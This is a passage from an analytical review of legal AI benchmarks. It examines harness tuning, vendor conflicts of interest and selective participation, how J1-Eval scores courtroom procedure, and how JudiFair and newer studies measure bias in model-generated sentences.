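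This changes the fifth gap listed by Liu and colleagues, the lack of a standard for fair comparison. Researchers now have a large shared set of tasks, which did not exist when the survey appeared, but they still have no shared procedure for running and grading those tasks.

### Should each model get its own set-up?

Prompt tuning means rewriting the instructions until they suit a particular model. Developers can also adapt a harness to suit a model, but Vals AI and Artificial Analysis each run every model through the same harness.

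The argument for tuning is that no common set-up is neutral, as the reversed ranking in LegalAgentBench showed. Harvey found a similar effect on the corporate lawyer tasks in APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark of professional work. Compared with Mercor's published scores, Harvey's harness raised Claude Fable 5's score by 7.7 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.2. A law firm choosing a model wants to know how well each would perform after reasonable preparation, which a single harness may not show.

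Tuning makes it hard to tell what a score measures. A model that gets a month of an engineer's attention will probably beat an equal model that gets an afternoon. Repeatedly tuning against the scored tasks can also raise the score without improving performance on other tasks. A small firm that uses a model as supplied learns little from a score that depended on expert preparation.

Evaluators could publish two results for each model, one from a common harness and one after a fixed amount of tuning. LAB suits this well because developers could tune on its public tasks and an outside evaluator could score the tuned system on its private ones. Fixes such as condensing long texts belong in the common harness because they remove technical failures without favouring a particular style of work.

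Scores for Harvey's Tenet, a version of the open-weight model Kimi K3 with further training for legal work, show how easily the effects of a model and its harness can be confused. Harvey reports that Tenet passes almost twice as many private LAB tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points. But Harvey itself ran Tenet, in a harness with an added command for finishing, and took the other models' scores from Vals AI because they were closer to its internal method than those of Artificial Analysis. On the APEX-Agents tasks, Kimi K3 without the extra training scores 67.5% in Harvey's harness, compared with its published 58.8%, so comparing Tenet with the published figure overstates the effect of the training. Harvey discloses these details, and readers can correct the APEX-Agents comparison by using the 67.5% figure.

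### When the seller writes the test

The legal AI company Harvey recently reached a valuation of $11 billion, according to LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB, an Open Source Long Horizon* (2026). Two competitors have published benchmarks of their own.

Legora (2026) describes a collection of 5,161 cases, from which it selects its Benchmark for Agentic Reasoning. Law firms supplied real client matters, and some of the work would take a senior associate weeks. Legora gives important criteria more weight and rejects all-pass scoring because that method hides differences between systems on hard work. It reports each model's quality only relative to the average. Outsiders can see how a case works from the one published example, but they cannot reproduce the ranking because the other cases are confidential.

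Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw research service, tests its CoCounsel product on a benchmark called CoCoBench. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes one task, written by a former antitrust partner at a large law firm, in which the agent must research the law and write a memo on possible defences for a client facing an antitrust complaint. In an evaluation of 50 tasks, estimated to take a lawyer six hours each on average, CoCounsel finished each in under eight minutes. Attorneys rated its answer above the expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks.

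University researchers would struggle to pay for work on this scale or to obtain client files. The companies also know which errors matter to their customers. CoCoBench, for example, separates invented authorities from real ones that do not support the claim, and grades how serious each mismatch is.

The companies also profit from the results. Alexander is the Thomson Reuters vice president responsible for CoCounsel's reliability, and the article reports scores only for CoCounsel, although it claims that realistic evaluation changes "the leaderboard". It does not say whether the attorneys knew which answer came from the machine, and knowing this can affect lawyers' ratings. Legora ran the same models through its product in May and again in July, and attributes an average improvement of about 5% to its harness. But its engineers use failures on these cases to decide what to fix, so some of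 the gain may be specific to the test.

Harvey's position is more complicated because it mainly ranks other companies' models. Sourcery's *Harvey Co-Founder & Head of Applied Research on the Token Reckoning* lists the OpenAI Startup Fund and GV, Google's venture capital arm, among Harvey's investors. The first results show no sign of favouritism towards OpenAI or Google, since Anthropic's models took the top places. Tenet creates a more direct conflict, because Harvey now competes on a benchmark while controlling its private tasks. Harvey also advises law firms to combine several models, which suits its business because it builds its product on other companies' models.

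Harvey allows more checking than the other two. Anyone can inspect its public tasks, rubrics and harness, which let Vals AI repair the redline problem. Even so, the outside rankings are not fully independent. Vals AI lists Harvey as an industry partner, Artificial Analysis developed version 1.1 of its test with Harvey, and Mercor helped build Tenet's training data.

### Testing commercial products from outside

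LAB rankings mostly test models, but lawyers often buy products that add a legal database, a search system and hidden instructions. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, 2025) is the formal publication of the Stanford study behind the one-in-six figure above. It describes the first preregistered test of legal research tools, meaning that the team fixed its method in advance. The study found that vendors had overstated their claims of eliminating hallucinations, and that such claims are hard to check because the systems are closed.

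Access was already uneven at that time. LexisNexis (2024) stated that Westlaw's AI research tool was not yet available to law schools, while its own had been open to all law faculty and students since February 2024. LexisNexis had an interest in pointing this out because Westlaw is a rival.

Vals AI tried to compare legal AI products with their makers' cooperation. Its February 2025 report covers CoCounsel, Harvey Assistant, vLex's Vincent AI and Vecflow's Oliver on seven kinds of task. LexisNexis withdrew its product from those tasks after Vals AI had begun evaluating it. The other companies could choose which tasks to enter. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that Thomson Reuters entered CoCounsel in four, beat the lawyers in the study on all of them and had the highest average across those four. That average does not cover the three tasks it skipped.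 Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* nevertheless cites the study as showing that CoCounsel outperforms other vendors in core tasks.

Participation was worse for legal research, which Vals AI reported separately in October 2025. It tested Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT on 200 questions of US law. According to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and gave no reason. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the test was not designed for enterprise tools. That objection may be fair, but a company that can withdraw before publication can also avoid a bad result. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that, as a result, all the market leaders were missing.

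Contract terms may discourage researchers from testing products without the vendor's consent. Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that AI companies' terms of use can deter good-faith research, and that courts have strong reasons not to enforce many of them. Their argument is about AI companies in general, so it is not evidence that any legal vendor has used its terms to stop a test. The documented obstacles are vendors withdrawing from tests or entering them selectively, and limited access to products.

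Law firms hold evidence that could fill part of the gap. The Australian firm Allens (2025) had 23 senior lawyers mark general-purpose models on Australian law, but left Harvey, CoCounsel and Lexis+ AI out of the published report. The firm still benchmarks several such products internally.

Harvey gave Mercor access to Tenet for a test on APEX, an older Mercor benchmark that includes legal work. Mercor ran the model on 100 private tasks and did not show Harvey the tasks, the runs or the individual scores. This suggests a better arrangement, in which legal vendors accept the same terms from an evaluator that, unlike Mercor, does not also help to build their training data.

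## Can a benchmark tell whether legal procedure was followed?

Harvey's benchmark and most of the other tests described so far grade a finished document or answer. In court, how a decision was reached also matters. If a judge rules for a landlord without letting the tenant reply, an appeal court can set the ruling aside, even if the tenant had no good defence. *LawThinker* (Yang, Deng et al., 2026) makes the related point that an appeal court may overturn a judgment based on a statute that does not apply, even when the outcome is right. Applying the wrong statute is a legal error rather than a procedural one, but benchmarks often count both as "process", which affects how to read their results.

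To measure procedural compliance, a benchmark has to turn it into questions that a grader can answer from a record of the hearing. Did every required step take place, in the right order? Did each party learn of its rights and of the case against it? Could each party respond to the other's evidence and arguments? Did the judge give reasons? Liu and colleagues gave J1-Eval, the scoring system in *Ready Jurist One*, as their example of such a test.

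### How J1-Eval scores a hearing

Jia and colleagues built J1-Envs, a set of six simulated legal settings at three levels of difficulty. At the first level, the tested model answers questions from a member of the public, either on a list of topics or about an incident whose details the model has to ask for. At the second, it acts as a lawyer who interviews a client and then drafts a complaint or a defence. At the third, it acts as the judge in a civil or criminal court, while other LLMs play the parties, lawyers and prosecutor.

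The material is Chinese. The questions for the first level come from articles by legal experts, and the cases for the other two come from court judgments. The benchmark has 508 instances: 160 at the first level, 186 at the second and 162 at the third. The main text of the paper gives 192 for the third level, which would make the total 538, but the count by scenario (93 civil and 69 criminal hearings) confirms 162. The same 93 civil judgments are used for the complaints, the defences and the civil hearings, so the 508 instances come from only 322 sources.

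Six scores measure outcomes:

- whether yes/no answers are correct, with half credit for conditionally acceptable ones
- how well open answers cover a reference answer
- whether a drafted document has the right content
- how closely a civil judgment matches the real court's
- whether the criminal charge is correct
- how far the fine and sentence are from the real ones (left out of the averages)

Four scores measure process. The format score checks a drafted document's section labels and drops to zero if the sections are in the wrong order. The reasoning score compares the judge's reasons with those of the real court, and the cited-law score checks whether both cite the same legal provisions. Only the procedural-following score measures how the model ran the hearing.

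For a civil case, that score is based on a list of 20 items in five stages. In the preparation stage, the judge must verify who the parties are, announce the panel, explain the parties' rights and ask each side whether it wants a judge replaced. The investigation stage covers claims, defences, evidence and the judge's questions. In the debate stage, each side argues and may add something at the end. The judge then offers mediation and, in the last stage, gives a reasoned judgment. The criminal version has three stages, with no separate debate.

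GPT-4o divides the record into stages and answers a yes/no question about each required action. An action in the wrong stage does not count. If the judge performs several actions in one turn, only the first counts. A model that acts out the whole trial in a single speech fails.

A stage counts as complete only if the judge performs every action in it. Llama 3.3, for example, performed 78.9% of the civil actions but completed only 53.8% of the stages. This rule makes longer stages harder to complete. A judge with an independent 90% chance of performing each action would complete the eight-item preparation stage 43% of the time and the four-item debate 66% of the time. The difference may help explain why Yang and colleagues found that most methods completed fewer than a quarter of preparation stages but more than half of debates. The published score for civil procedure is less strict than the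 rule suggests. For most models, it lies between the percentage of stages completed and the percentage of actions performed, and for six of them, including GPT-4o, it equals the average of the two.

Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. DeepSeek-V3's civil procedure score is 24.0, although it completed 36.6% of stages and 46.5% of actions. InternLM3 is listed as completing 38.1% of civil actions in an average of 1.1 turns, which should be impossible if each turn can earn credit for only one action. The scores of individual models therefore deserve some caution.

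### Is procedure what holds models back?

Jia and colleagues tested 17 models in 2025, and all of them scored lower for process than for outcomes. GPT-4o averaged 62.2 out of 100 for outcomes and 46.8 for process, and Claude 3.7 averaged 62.3 and 50.2. Jia and colleagues conclude that models fail because they cannot follow procedure, not because they lack legal knowledge, and that a precise judgment requires following procedure.

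The court results of the two leading models do not fit this conclusion well.

| Score | GPT-4o, civil | Claude 3.7, civil | GPT-4o, criminal | Claude 3.7, criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure followed | 87.0 | 65.8 | 49.3 | 56.9 |
| Judgment (civil) or charge (criminal) | 28.5 | 21.2 | 60.9 | 88.4 |
| Legal reasoning | 50.2 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 72.8 |
| Cited law | 13.9 | 17.5 | 27.0 | 41.1 |

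In civil court, GPT-4o carried out most of the required steps but usually gave a judgment unlike the real one. Its low process average comes largely from scores that don't measure court procedure. Only two of the eight scores in that average do. Four others measure reasoning and cited law, which depend on legal knowledge at least as much as on procedure. Without those four, the average rises from 46.8 to about 60, close to GPT-4o's outcome average.

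The remaining two are format scores for drafted documents, and some of the failures are clerical. For example, GPT-4o left bracketed template text in 31% of its complaints.

The outcome average also includes easier work, such as entering the parties' details in a complaint, so it is fairer to compare the court scenarios alone. In those, both models did better on procedure. GPT-4o averages 68 for procedure and 45 for the judgment and charge, and Claude 3.7 averages 61 and 55. Criminal court alone does show the pattern the paper describes, but the charge is a weak test of judgment because the prosecutor is given the charge and can state it during the hearing.

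One of the paper's examples suggests that the problem is a lack of legal knowledge. A driver hit a depression in a road, burst a tyre and sued the company responsible for maintenance. GPT-4o, as judge, completed most of the steps in a 32-turn hearing and held the company fully liable. The real court found that the driver had also been careless and reduced the company's share of the liability. Jia and colleagues say GPT-4o erred because it cited only basic provisions of the Civil Code and missed the Supreme Court's interpretations of them.

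They also report that models with higher process scores consistently have higher outcome scores. There are exceptions. For example, Gemma 3 27B beats DeepSeek-V3 on process (43.3 to 40.6) but loses on outcomes (51.5 to 57.6). The scoring method also creates some of the correlation, because a judge who never reaches the end of the hearing delivers no judgment to score.

DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest example of a model whose obstacle is conducting the hearing. It averaged 1.2 turns in civil court and 1.3 in criminal court, and named the correct charge in only 1.4% of criminal cases. Yet it scored 0.970 out of 1 on charges in *ChJGBench* (2026), which tests the writing of Chinese judgments. The measures differ, but the gap is far too large for ignorance of criminal law to explain. GPT-4o, by contrast, has more trouble with the law than with conducting the hearing in civil court.

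### What happens when procedure improves

Two later studies reran J1-Eval with methods meant to improve the models' work. Yang and colleagues built LawThinker, an agent that looks up legal material and checks each result for accuracy, relevance and procedural compliance before using it. *Test-Time Agent Evolution for Long-Horizon Legal Reasoning* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, October 2026) describes TALA, a method that saves lessons from earlier cases and checks every planned statement against a list of requirements for the speaker's role. The table gives civil court scores with Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, as the judge.

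| Study and method | Procedure | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, model alone | 42.5 | 16.7 |
| Yang and colleagues, ReAct | 39.2 | 21.6 |
| Yang and colleagues, LawThinker | 50.3 | 28.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, model alone | 21.0 | 5.8 |
| Chen and colleagues, TALA | 85.0 | 23.3 |

With ReAct, which adds searches but no systematic checking, judgments improved while procedure got slightly worse. So better judgments do not require better procedure, at least over this range. TALA quadrupled both scores, but judgment reached only 23.3, compared with 85.0 for procedure. With TALA, the small model InternLM3-8B rose from 5.7 to 88.9 on procedure but only from 1.5 to 17.5 on judgment. When Chen and colleagues ran GLM-4-9B with LawThinker, it scored 72.0 on civil procedure but failed to produce a judgment that could be scored.

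Both methods also change the model's knowledge or memory, so these experiments do not test procedure alone. TALA also checks the other participants' statements, which gives the judge a more orderly courtroom to manage. Its high procedure scores partly show that a model will follow a list of requirements when software enforces it, which is useful for building a product but less informative about the model itself.

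The two studies also report different baselines. Qwen3-32B alone scores 42.5 for civil procedure in one and 21.0 in the other, compared with 52.7 in the original paper. The models playing the other roles differ, and so does the grader in the TALA study. Jia and colleagues had already found that the models in the other roles can affect scores. When they replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-32B in those roles, GPT-4o's score as a judge fell only from 87.0 to 80.9 in civil court, but from 49.3 to 21.1 in criminal court. Repeated runs of the same set-up differed by only about a point, so chance does not explain the drop.

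Neither rerun includes a leading model from 2026. The newest model in them is the small Qwen3.5-4B, which scored 27.8 on civil procedure without help. *ChJGBench* covers newer models, and GPT-5.4 scores 0.973 on charges, but it does not test whether they can run a hearing. *LegalWorld* tested GPT-5.2 and others as lawyers, but its ratings of procedural compliance apply to the whole simulation. The J1-Eval scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 are best read as results from 2025.

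### A completed step may still be unfair

A checklist records whether the judge asked the defendant to respond, but not whether the judge took any notice of the response. A judge who invites every objection and ignores them all can therefore earn full marks for procedure. The reasoning score does not measure this either, because it compares the judge's reasons with those of the real court, not with what the parties said in the simulated hearing.

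The problem is worse in J1-Envs's criminal court. The instructions tell the model playing the defendant to sound remorseful and to answer "No objection to the evidence" whenever the judge asks. The defence lawyer has arguments to present, but the defendant never personally disputes any evidence. A more demanding test would have the defendant raise a serious objection and check whether the judge lets the prosecutor answer it and addresses it in the judgment.

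The judge model also receives the list of steps in advance, with an instruction to handle each in a separate round. Prior knowledge of the procedure therefore gives a model no advantage, and the score measures how well it follows a written agenda while managing a long conversation.

Under the completion rule, all missed items within a stage count equally. The debate stage fails if the judge forgets to ask whether the plaintiff has anything to add, and it also fails if the defendant never gets to argue. An appeal court would treat these errors very differently. In *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents in regulated businesses, the grader labels each finding critical, major or minor and cites the event in the log that supports it. Any failed finding still fails that part of the test, but the labels would let a reader separate serious breaches from small ones, and legal benchmarks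 could adopt this method.

The grader can also be wrong about whether a step took place. Seven evaluators with law degrees marked 20 cases in each J1 scenario, and GPT-4o's marks differed from theirs by only 0.03 on average. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, and the differences varied almost twice as widely in civil court as in any other scenario.

A party can follow every procedural rule and still pursue an unfair purpose. In *LegalSim* (2025), software checks each move by the plaintiff and defendant agents against coded procedural rules. The agents learn tactics that stay within those rules but raise the opponent's costs, use up time or press for a settlement despite a weak case. The simulation is useful for finding weak points in the rules because it reveals conduct that would pass a compliance checklist.

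### Procedure in other legal systems

The J1 checklist would be inaccurate for many foreign courts. It requires the judge to question both parties and ask whether they agree to mediation. An American trial judge who left the questioning to the lawyers and never mentioned mediation would fail two of the five stages without having done anything wrong. The software is plausibly "readily adaptable" to other legal systems, as Jia and colleagues say of their approach, but somebody would have to rewrite the roles and the steps.

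Most work on other legal systems approaches procedure differently. *SAMVAD* (2025), which simulates judicial deliberation in India, measures how many of the agents deciding the case contribute in each round, whether their arguments mention key facts and principles, and how often repeated runs reach the same verdict. The participation rate doesn't show whether the parties got a hearing, because it covers only the agents deciding the case.

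A test can also cover procedural rules without a simulated hearing, as with the US appeal deadlines in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*. Someone who has 60 days to appeal against a federal agency but is told 30 could wrongly give up on day 40.

*LexAgentHallu* (2026) sorts such mistakes by type, with examples that fit Chinese law. The examples include choosing the wrong court, giving 10 days instead of 15 for a civil appeal, and confusing the dismissal of an action over a procedural defect with the rejection of the claim itself. Categories like these should transfer to other countries more easily than a list of courtroom steps, since most legal systems have rules on which court hears a case and how long a party has to appeal. Each country would still need its own set of correct answers.

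### Why such metrics are rare

The procedural-following score is the only score in J1-Eval with no reference answer from a real case. The source judgments contain the verdict, the reasons and the provisions applied, so a benchmark can extract them automatically. But a judgment rarely records whether the judge told the defendant about the right to ask for a different judge. A transcript would, but transcripts are much harder to obtain in bulk. *LegalWorld* also relies on judgments and collected 75,309 pairs of them from a public Chinese database.

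Without transcripts, legal experts have to write the list of steps and decide what counts as completing each one. Liu and colleagues note that reference data written by people is costly and hard to scale, and procedural lists are especially poor value because each one fits only one type of hearing in one country. Testing is also expensive. A full run of one *LegalWorld* case, from consultation to appeal, uses about 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and *LegalWorld*'s main experiments cover only 100 cases.

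The steps the law requires can also change during a real proceeding, for example when a defendant brings a counterclaim or argues that the case belongs in another court. *LegalWorld* leaves out counterclaims, objections to jurisdiction and failed settlements for now, and the fixed list in J1-Eval doesn't allow for them either. Both therefore test routine hearings, where a judge probably has the fewest chances to make a serious procedural mistake.

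## How is fairness in legal decisions measured, and why is it rarely tested?

A judge can carry out every step of a hearing and still give a woman a longer sentence than a man who did the same thing. A procedural checklist would not reveal this, and neither would an accuracy score if both sentences were within the normal range. Detecting it requires a definition of fairness, and the same model can be fair under one definition and unfair under another.

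### Three definitions

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, test models that act as judges in criminal cases. Their simplest fairness requirement is that cases that are legally alike get the same decision. In a counterfactual test, they change one legally irrelevant fact, such as the defendant's sex, and check whether the decision changes. They call the share of decisions that change "inconsistency".

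Hu and colleagues use "bias" to mean a systematic shift in one direction. Decisions can also change without favouring anyone, for example if women get a few months more than men in some cases and a few months less in others. Their last measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, compares the model's sentences with those of real courts. A model scores badly if its errors are larger for one group than for another, whether the sentences are too long or too short.

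Some invented figures show how these definitions come apart. Suppose that courts gave 150 months to every defendant, male or female.

| Model's sentences for men | Model's sentences for women | Shift against women | Average error, men | Average error, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 150 | 200 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 150 | 100 in half the cases, 200 in the rest | 0 | 0 | 50 |
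| 200 | 200 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Suppose the correct sentence is 150 months for both men and women. A model that gives men 100 months and women 200 is heavily biased, but its errors are equal in size. If it gives men 150 months and women 200, it is biased and its errors are unequal. If it gives men 150 months and women either 100 or 200 at random, the averages match and there is no bias, but only women's sentences vary by chance. Giving everyone 200 months satisfies all three definitions of fairness, although every sentence is 50 months too long.

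Fairness tests of legal language models predate chatbots. FairLex (2022), described in Küçük and Can's review, tested models in five languages on existing cases from the European Court of Human Rights and from courts in the United States, Switzerland and China. But the men and women in existing cases may also differ in what they did, so a gap in a model's results between the two groups is hard to interpret. Testing a model on two versions of the same case that differ in only one fact, such as the person's sex, removes this problem.

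### How JudiFair works

Hu and colleagues built JudiFair, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues gave as their example of a fairness test. It starts from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. Legal experts drew up 65 "labels", facts that should not normally affect a sentence. Twenty-five concern the crime and the people involved, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity, religion and savings, or the time of day. The other 40 concern the proceedings, such as the judge's age, the type of defence lawyer and whether the court broadcast the trial online.

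The labels have 161 possible values. For each value, the researchers added a short sentence to the case, such as "Defendant is female", and changed nothing else. Multiplying 1,100 judgments by 161 values gives the 177,100 altered cases in the dataset. That total apparently includes combinations that the team excluded from the analysis because the added fact is legally relevant to that offence.

The model is prompted to act as a judge proficient in Chinese law and return the crime, the verdict, the type of punishment and the number of months, with no explanation. Each version of a case is a separate query, so the model can't compare versions. The study covers 16 models released between January 2024 and January 2025. The main results are for 15 of them at temperature 0, the setting that minimizes randomness in word choice.

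The inconsistency rate is a weighted average over the labels:

Inconsistency = Σ(w × p) / Σw

Here *p* is the share of judgments in which the output changes when the label's value changes, and *w* is the number of usable judgments for that label. If changing the defendant's sex altered the output in 10% of 1,000 cases, and changing the occupation altered it in 20% of 500, the combined rate would be 13.3%.

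To measure bias, Hu and colleagues run a regression for each label:

ln(sentence + 1) = constant + effect of the altered fact + effect of the case + error

The effect of the case (a "fixed effect") accounts for everything that stays the same across its versions, so the regression compares a robbery only with other versions of the same robbery. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the sentence length, a coefficient of 0.05 means the altered fact makes sentences about 5% longer.

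For unequal errors, they run the same kind of regression on the absolute difference, in months, between the model's sentence and the real one.

Testing so many labels will produce some false alarms. One value of each label, such as "male", serves as the point of comparison, which leaves 96 values to test. At a significance threshold of 10%, about ten of them would look significant by luck. A Bernoulli test gives the probability that luck alone would produce at least *k* significant results:

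P = Σ C(96, l) × 0.1^l × 0.9^(96 − l), summed from l = k to 96

A very small P suggests that at least some of the effects are real. Hu and colleagues repeat the test with a threshold of 5%.

### What the models did

Fourteen of the 15 models showed significant bias at temperature 0, and 14 showed significantly unequal errors. On average, about 26 of the 65 labels affected a model's sentences. Microsoft's Phi 4 was affected by the most labels, 39. LFM 40B, the only model without significant overall bias, was affected by 12.

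Hu and colleagues give the average inconsistency as "over 15%" in one sentence and "around 18%" in the next, but the figures in their results table average 20.6%. The median is 17.3%, so a typical model changed its output in about one case in six. Two models, LFM 40B (58.8%) and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 (55.1%), are far above the rest. Without them, the average is 15.0%.

The models' sentences were also inaccurate. The average error was 65 months, ranging from 46 months for the DeepSeek model to 111 for LFM 40B. The error averaged 219% of the real sentence. A sentence that is too short can't be off by more than 100%, so many of the models' sentences must have been far too long.

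Hu and colleagues conclude that the models' biases tend to mirror those of human courts, and that models affected by the defendant's sex generally treat women more leniently. Their detailed results do not support the claim about women. The table converts the coefficients into percentages for nine models in which the defendant's sex had a significant effect.

| Model | Sentence if the defendant is a woman rather than a man | Sentence if the defendant is from an ethnic minority rather than Han |
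|---|---|---|
| GLM 4 | −3% | +2% |
| Phi 4 | −3% | not significant |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −4% | not significant |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | +4% | −6% |
| GLM 4 Flash | +6% | −9% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | +7% | −13% |
| Mistral Nemo | +8% | −13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +11% | −10% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | +11% | −12% |

Six of the nine models gave women longer sentences and ethnic minorities shorter ones. At least eight models also gave shorter sentences to defendants with no savings than to those with a million yuan, whereas critics of the courts usually fear the opposite. These differences are often not in the direction that research on human judges would predict.

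### How much weight can these results bear?

The Bernoulli test assumes that the labels are independent, but they are correlated because they all use the same pool of judgments and some, such as the judge's religion and ethnicity, are closely related. This correlation makes an unusually high count of biased labels more likely to occur by chance. That matters for borderline results, but it is unlikely to explain 39 biased labels when chance would produce about ten.

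A bigger problem is that the test counts a statistically significant effect of 1% the same as one of 40%. With around a thousand cases per label, even small effects can be significant, and most of the effects are below 10%. On a ten-year sentence, 3% is less than four months, which matters to the prisoner but is small compared with the average error of more than five years. The largest effect listed is also one of the strangest, with LFM 7B giving sentences about 40% shorter when the judge had no savings.

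Labels such as time of day and season can serve as a rough control because hardly anyone would expect discrimination based on them. Moving the crime from morning to afternoon shortened sentences by 1.5% to 3% in GLM 4 Flash, Qwen2.5 72B and Phi 4. Changing spring to summer lengthened them by 2% in Qwen2.5 72B and shortened them by 2% in Mistral Nemo. If a model's sentences change this much with the time of day, a 2% effect of ethnicity may reflect sensitivity to wording more than prejudice, though an effect of 11% or 13% is harder to explain that way.

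The inconsistency rate has a similar weakness, because it counts every change in output, including random ones. At temperature 1, which makes output more random, the rate for Qwen2.5 72B rises from 14% to 60%, although the altered facts are the same. Sending the identical prompt twice would show how much of the rate is noise, but the formula does not correct for it.

The measure of unequal errors adds less to the measure of bias than it appears to. If the real defendant was a man, the female version has no real sentence, so the regression compares the model's sentence for her with the one he received. If a model's sentences are already too long, any fact that lengthens them also increases the error. For Phi 4, every effect that appears in the results for both bias and unequal errors has the same direction in each, so its unequal errors largely reflect its biases. For Mistral Small 3, the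 published list of unequal errors repeats the bias coefficients line for line, apparently by mistake.

Hu and colleagues also report that more accurate models show more bias, which they interpret as a trade-off between learning real judicial patterns and avoiding unfairness. Across the 15 models, the number of biased labels and the average error have a correlation of −0.70. Without LFM 40B, the least accurate model, the correlation weakens to −0.42, which could easily be due to chance with 14 models (p is about 0.14). Less accurate models may also appear less biased because erratic output makes biases harder to detect. Phi 4's count of biased labels falls from 39 to 12 at temperature 1, where its output is more random, but this drop is not evidence that the model is fairer.

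Finally, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering. They found no improvement in newer models, but the release dates span only one year. The results are therefore weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

### Newer models and other legal systems

Three benchmarks from 2026 cover newer models, though none of them has a model sentence the same defendant twice with a single trait changed.

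*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests how well AI models help with a Korean judge's routine work, such as summarising judgments and finding precedents. It tests for bias by altering one trait in a real judgment, such as a party's sex or nationality. Thirteen models then classified a given statement, such as a summary of the case, as correct or incorrect. On the altered versions, GPT-5.4 answered correctly 65% of the time when the change concerned sex, 90% for nationality and 100% for social and economic status.

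These figures do not establish that GPT-5.4 is biased by sex, because they measure how often its answers were correct, not how often they changed between versions of an item. The main score has the same problem. A model passes an item only if it answers both versions correctly, so a model that makes the same mistake on both fails even though it treated the parties alike. Three other models, one of them with only nine billion parameters, scored 65% to 70% on the items about sex, which suggests that those items are harder. The bias tests also draw on only 28 source items.

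Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, wrote 697 scenarios in six areas, including criminal justice. Each describes two people who have identical qualifications but differ in traits such as race and sex. The researchers asked six models both what is likely to happen in each scenario and what should happen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 often predicted unequal outcomes but recommended equal ones. Their rates of equal treatment were higher for what should happen than for what is likely to happen, by an average of 0.55 for Sonnet and 0.52 for Opus. For GPT-5.5 the difference was close to zero or slightly negative, depending on the instructions. A difference near zero is not evidence of discrimination, because a model that answers "equal" to both questions also scores zero.

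The study also found that all six models favoured whoever came first in the prompt when they had to choose between two identical people. A test that always lists the white candidate first could therefore make this order effect look like racial bias. JudiFair avoids the problem by showing each version separately.

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented US criminal cases. The prompts gave each juror a background and a political leaning. The jurors were generally harsher towards defendants whose background was opposite to their own. This shows how models portray biased people, but not whether the same models would be biased when told to act as a neutral judge.

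### Why are such tests rare?

Liu and colleagues found little work on fairness. *TriBench-Ko* also notes that bias in legal LLMs has received less attention than other risks, and cites JudiFair as recent work on such bias.

Fairness is hard to test partly because researchers must decide which facts are irrelevant. A defendant's occupation should not affect the sentence for a bar fight, but in a bribery case it may be part of the crime. Hu and colleagues therefore exclude bribery, embezzlement and other offences by officials from the tests of occupation and education. They also exclude defendants under 18 or over 75 from the tests of age, because Chinese law treats these age groups differently.

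Some of these choices are still debatable. Two of the labels with the most bias are the level of the court and whether the defendant faced restrictions such as detention before trial. More serious cases usually go to higher courts, so a model may treat either as a sign of how serious the case is. That could still be unfair, since the facts of the crime have not changed, but it is a different fault from prejudice against a group.

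Much of this work has to be redone in each country. Household registration and Communist Party membership are obvious attributes to test in China but would make little sense in an American benchmark. Equal treatment is also a contested goal. Bhargava and colleagues adopt it, citing US anti-discrimination law, but acknowledge that supporters of affirmative action may want the disadvantaged person to be preferred when all else is equal.

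Court records are another obstacle because they often omit the traits that fairness tests examine. Only 13 of JudiFair's labels come from the annotated Chinese judgments it builds on. The researchers added the others, including sexual orientation and most details about judges and prosecutors. Wu reports a similar problem in the United States, where public records leave out jurors' profiles and much of the defendant's background for privacy and safety reasons.

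Researchers can invent the missing facts, but then the cases become less realistic. No ordinary case file contains the sentence "Judge has no savings", and the model may focus on it because it is odd. In a real file, a model would more often have to infer a trait from a name or an address. A model could ignore an explicit statement that a defendant belongs to a minority and still react to a minority name.

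Counterfactual tests also take a lot of computation, because the model has to process each judgment once for every value of every label. Running all of JudiFair on 15 models at one temperature would take about 2.7 million queries, each containing a long case description. Hu and colleagues chose mostly smaller models partly for efficiency, which helps explain why the most thorough test provides the least evidence about the strongest models.

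### When the reference judgments are themselves unfair

Many legal benchmarks use past judgments as reference answers, and those judgments contain the courts' biases. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reviews research on irrelevant influences on judges, including a study in which a 10°F rise in temperature reduced favourable decisions by 6.55%. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) found that sympathy for the defendant swayed US federal judges but not GPT-4o in a simulated appeal. A benchmark that rewarded agreement with those judges would have penalised the model for disregarding a legally irrelevant factor.

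Suppose a court gives men 100 months and women 90 for the same offence. A model that copies the court is biased, but it counts as fair if fairness is measured by comparing errors between groups, because its error is zero for both sexes. A model that gives everyone 100 months treats the sexes alike, but it counts as unfair by the same measure because its error is ten months for women and zero for men.

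*Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* argues that LLMs trained on past judgments and legal texts inherit the biases in them and sometimes amplify them. If so, the answers used to grade a model could share its biases, and high accuracy would conceal the problem.

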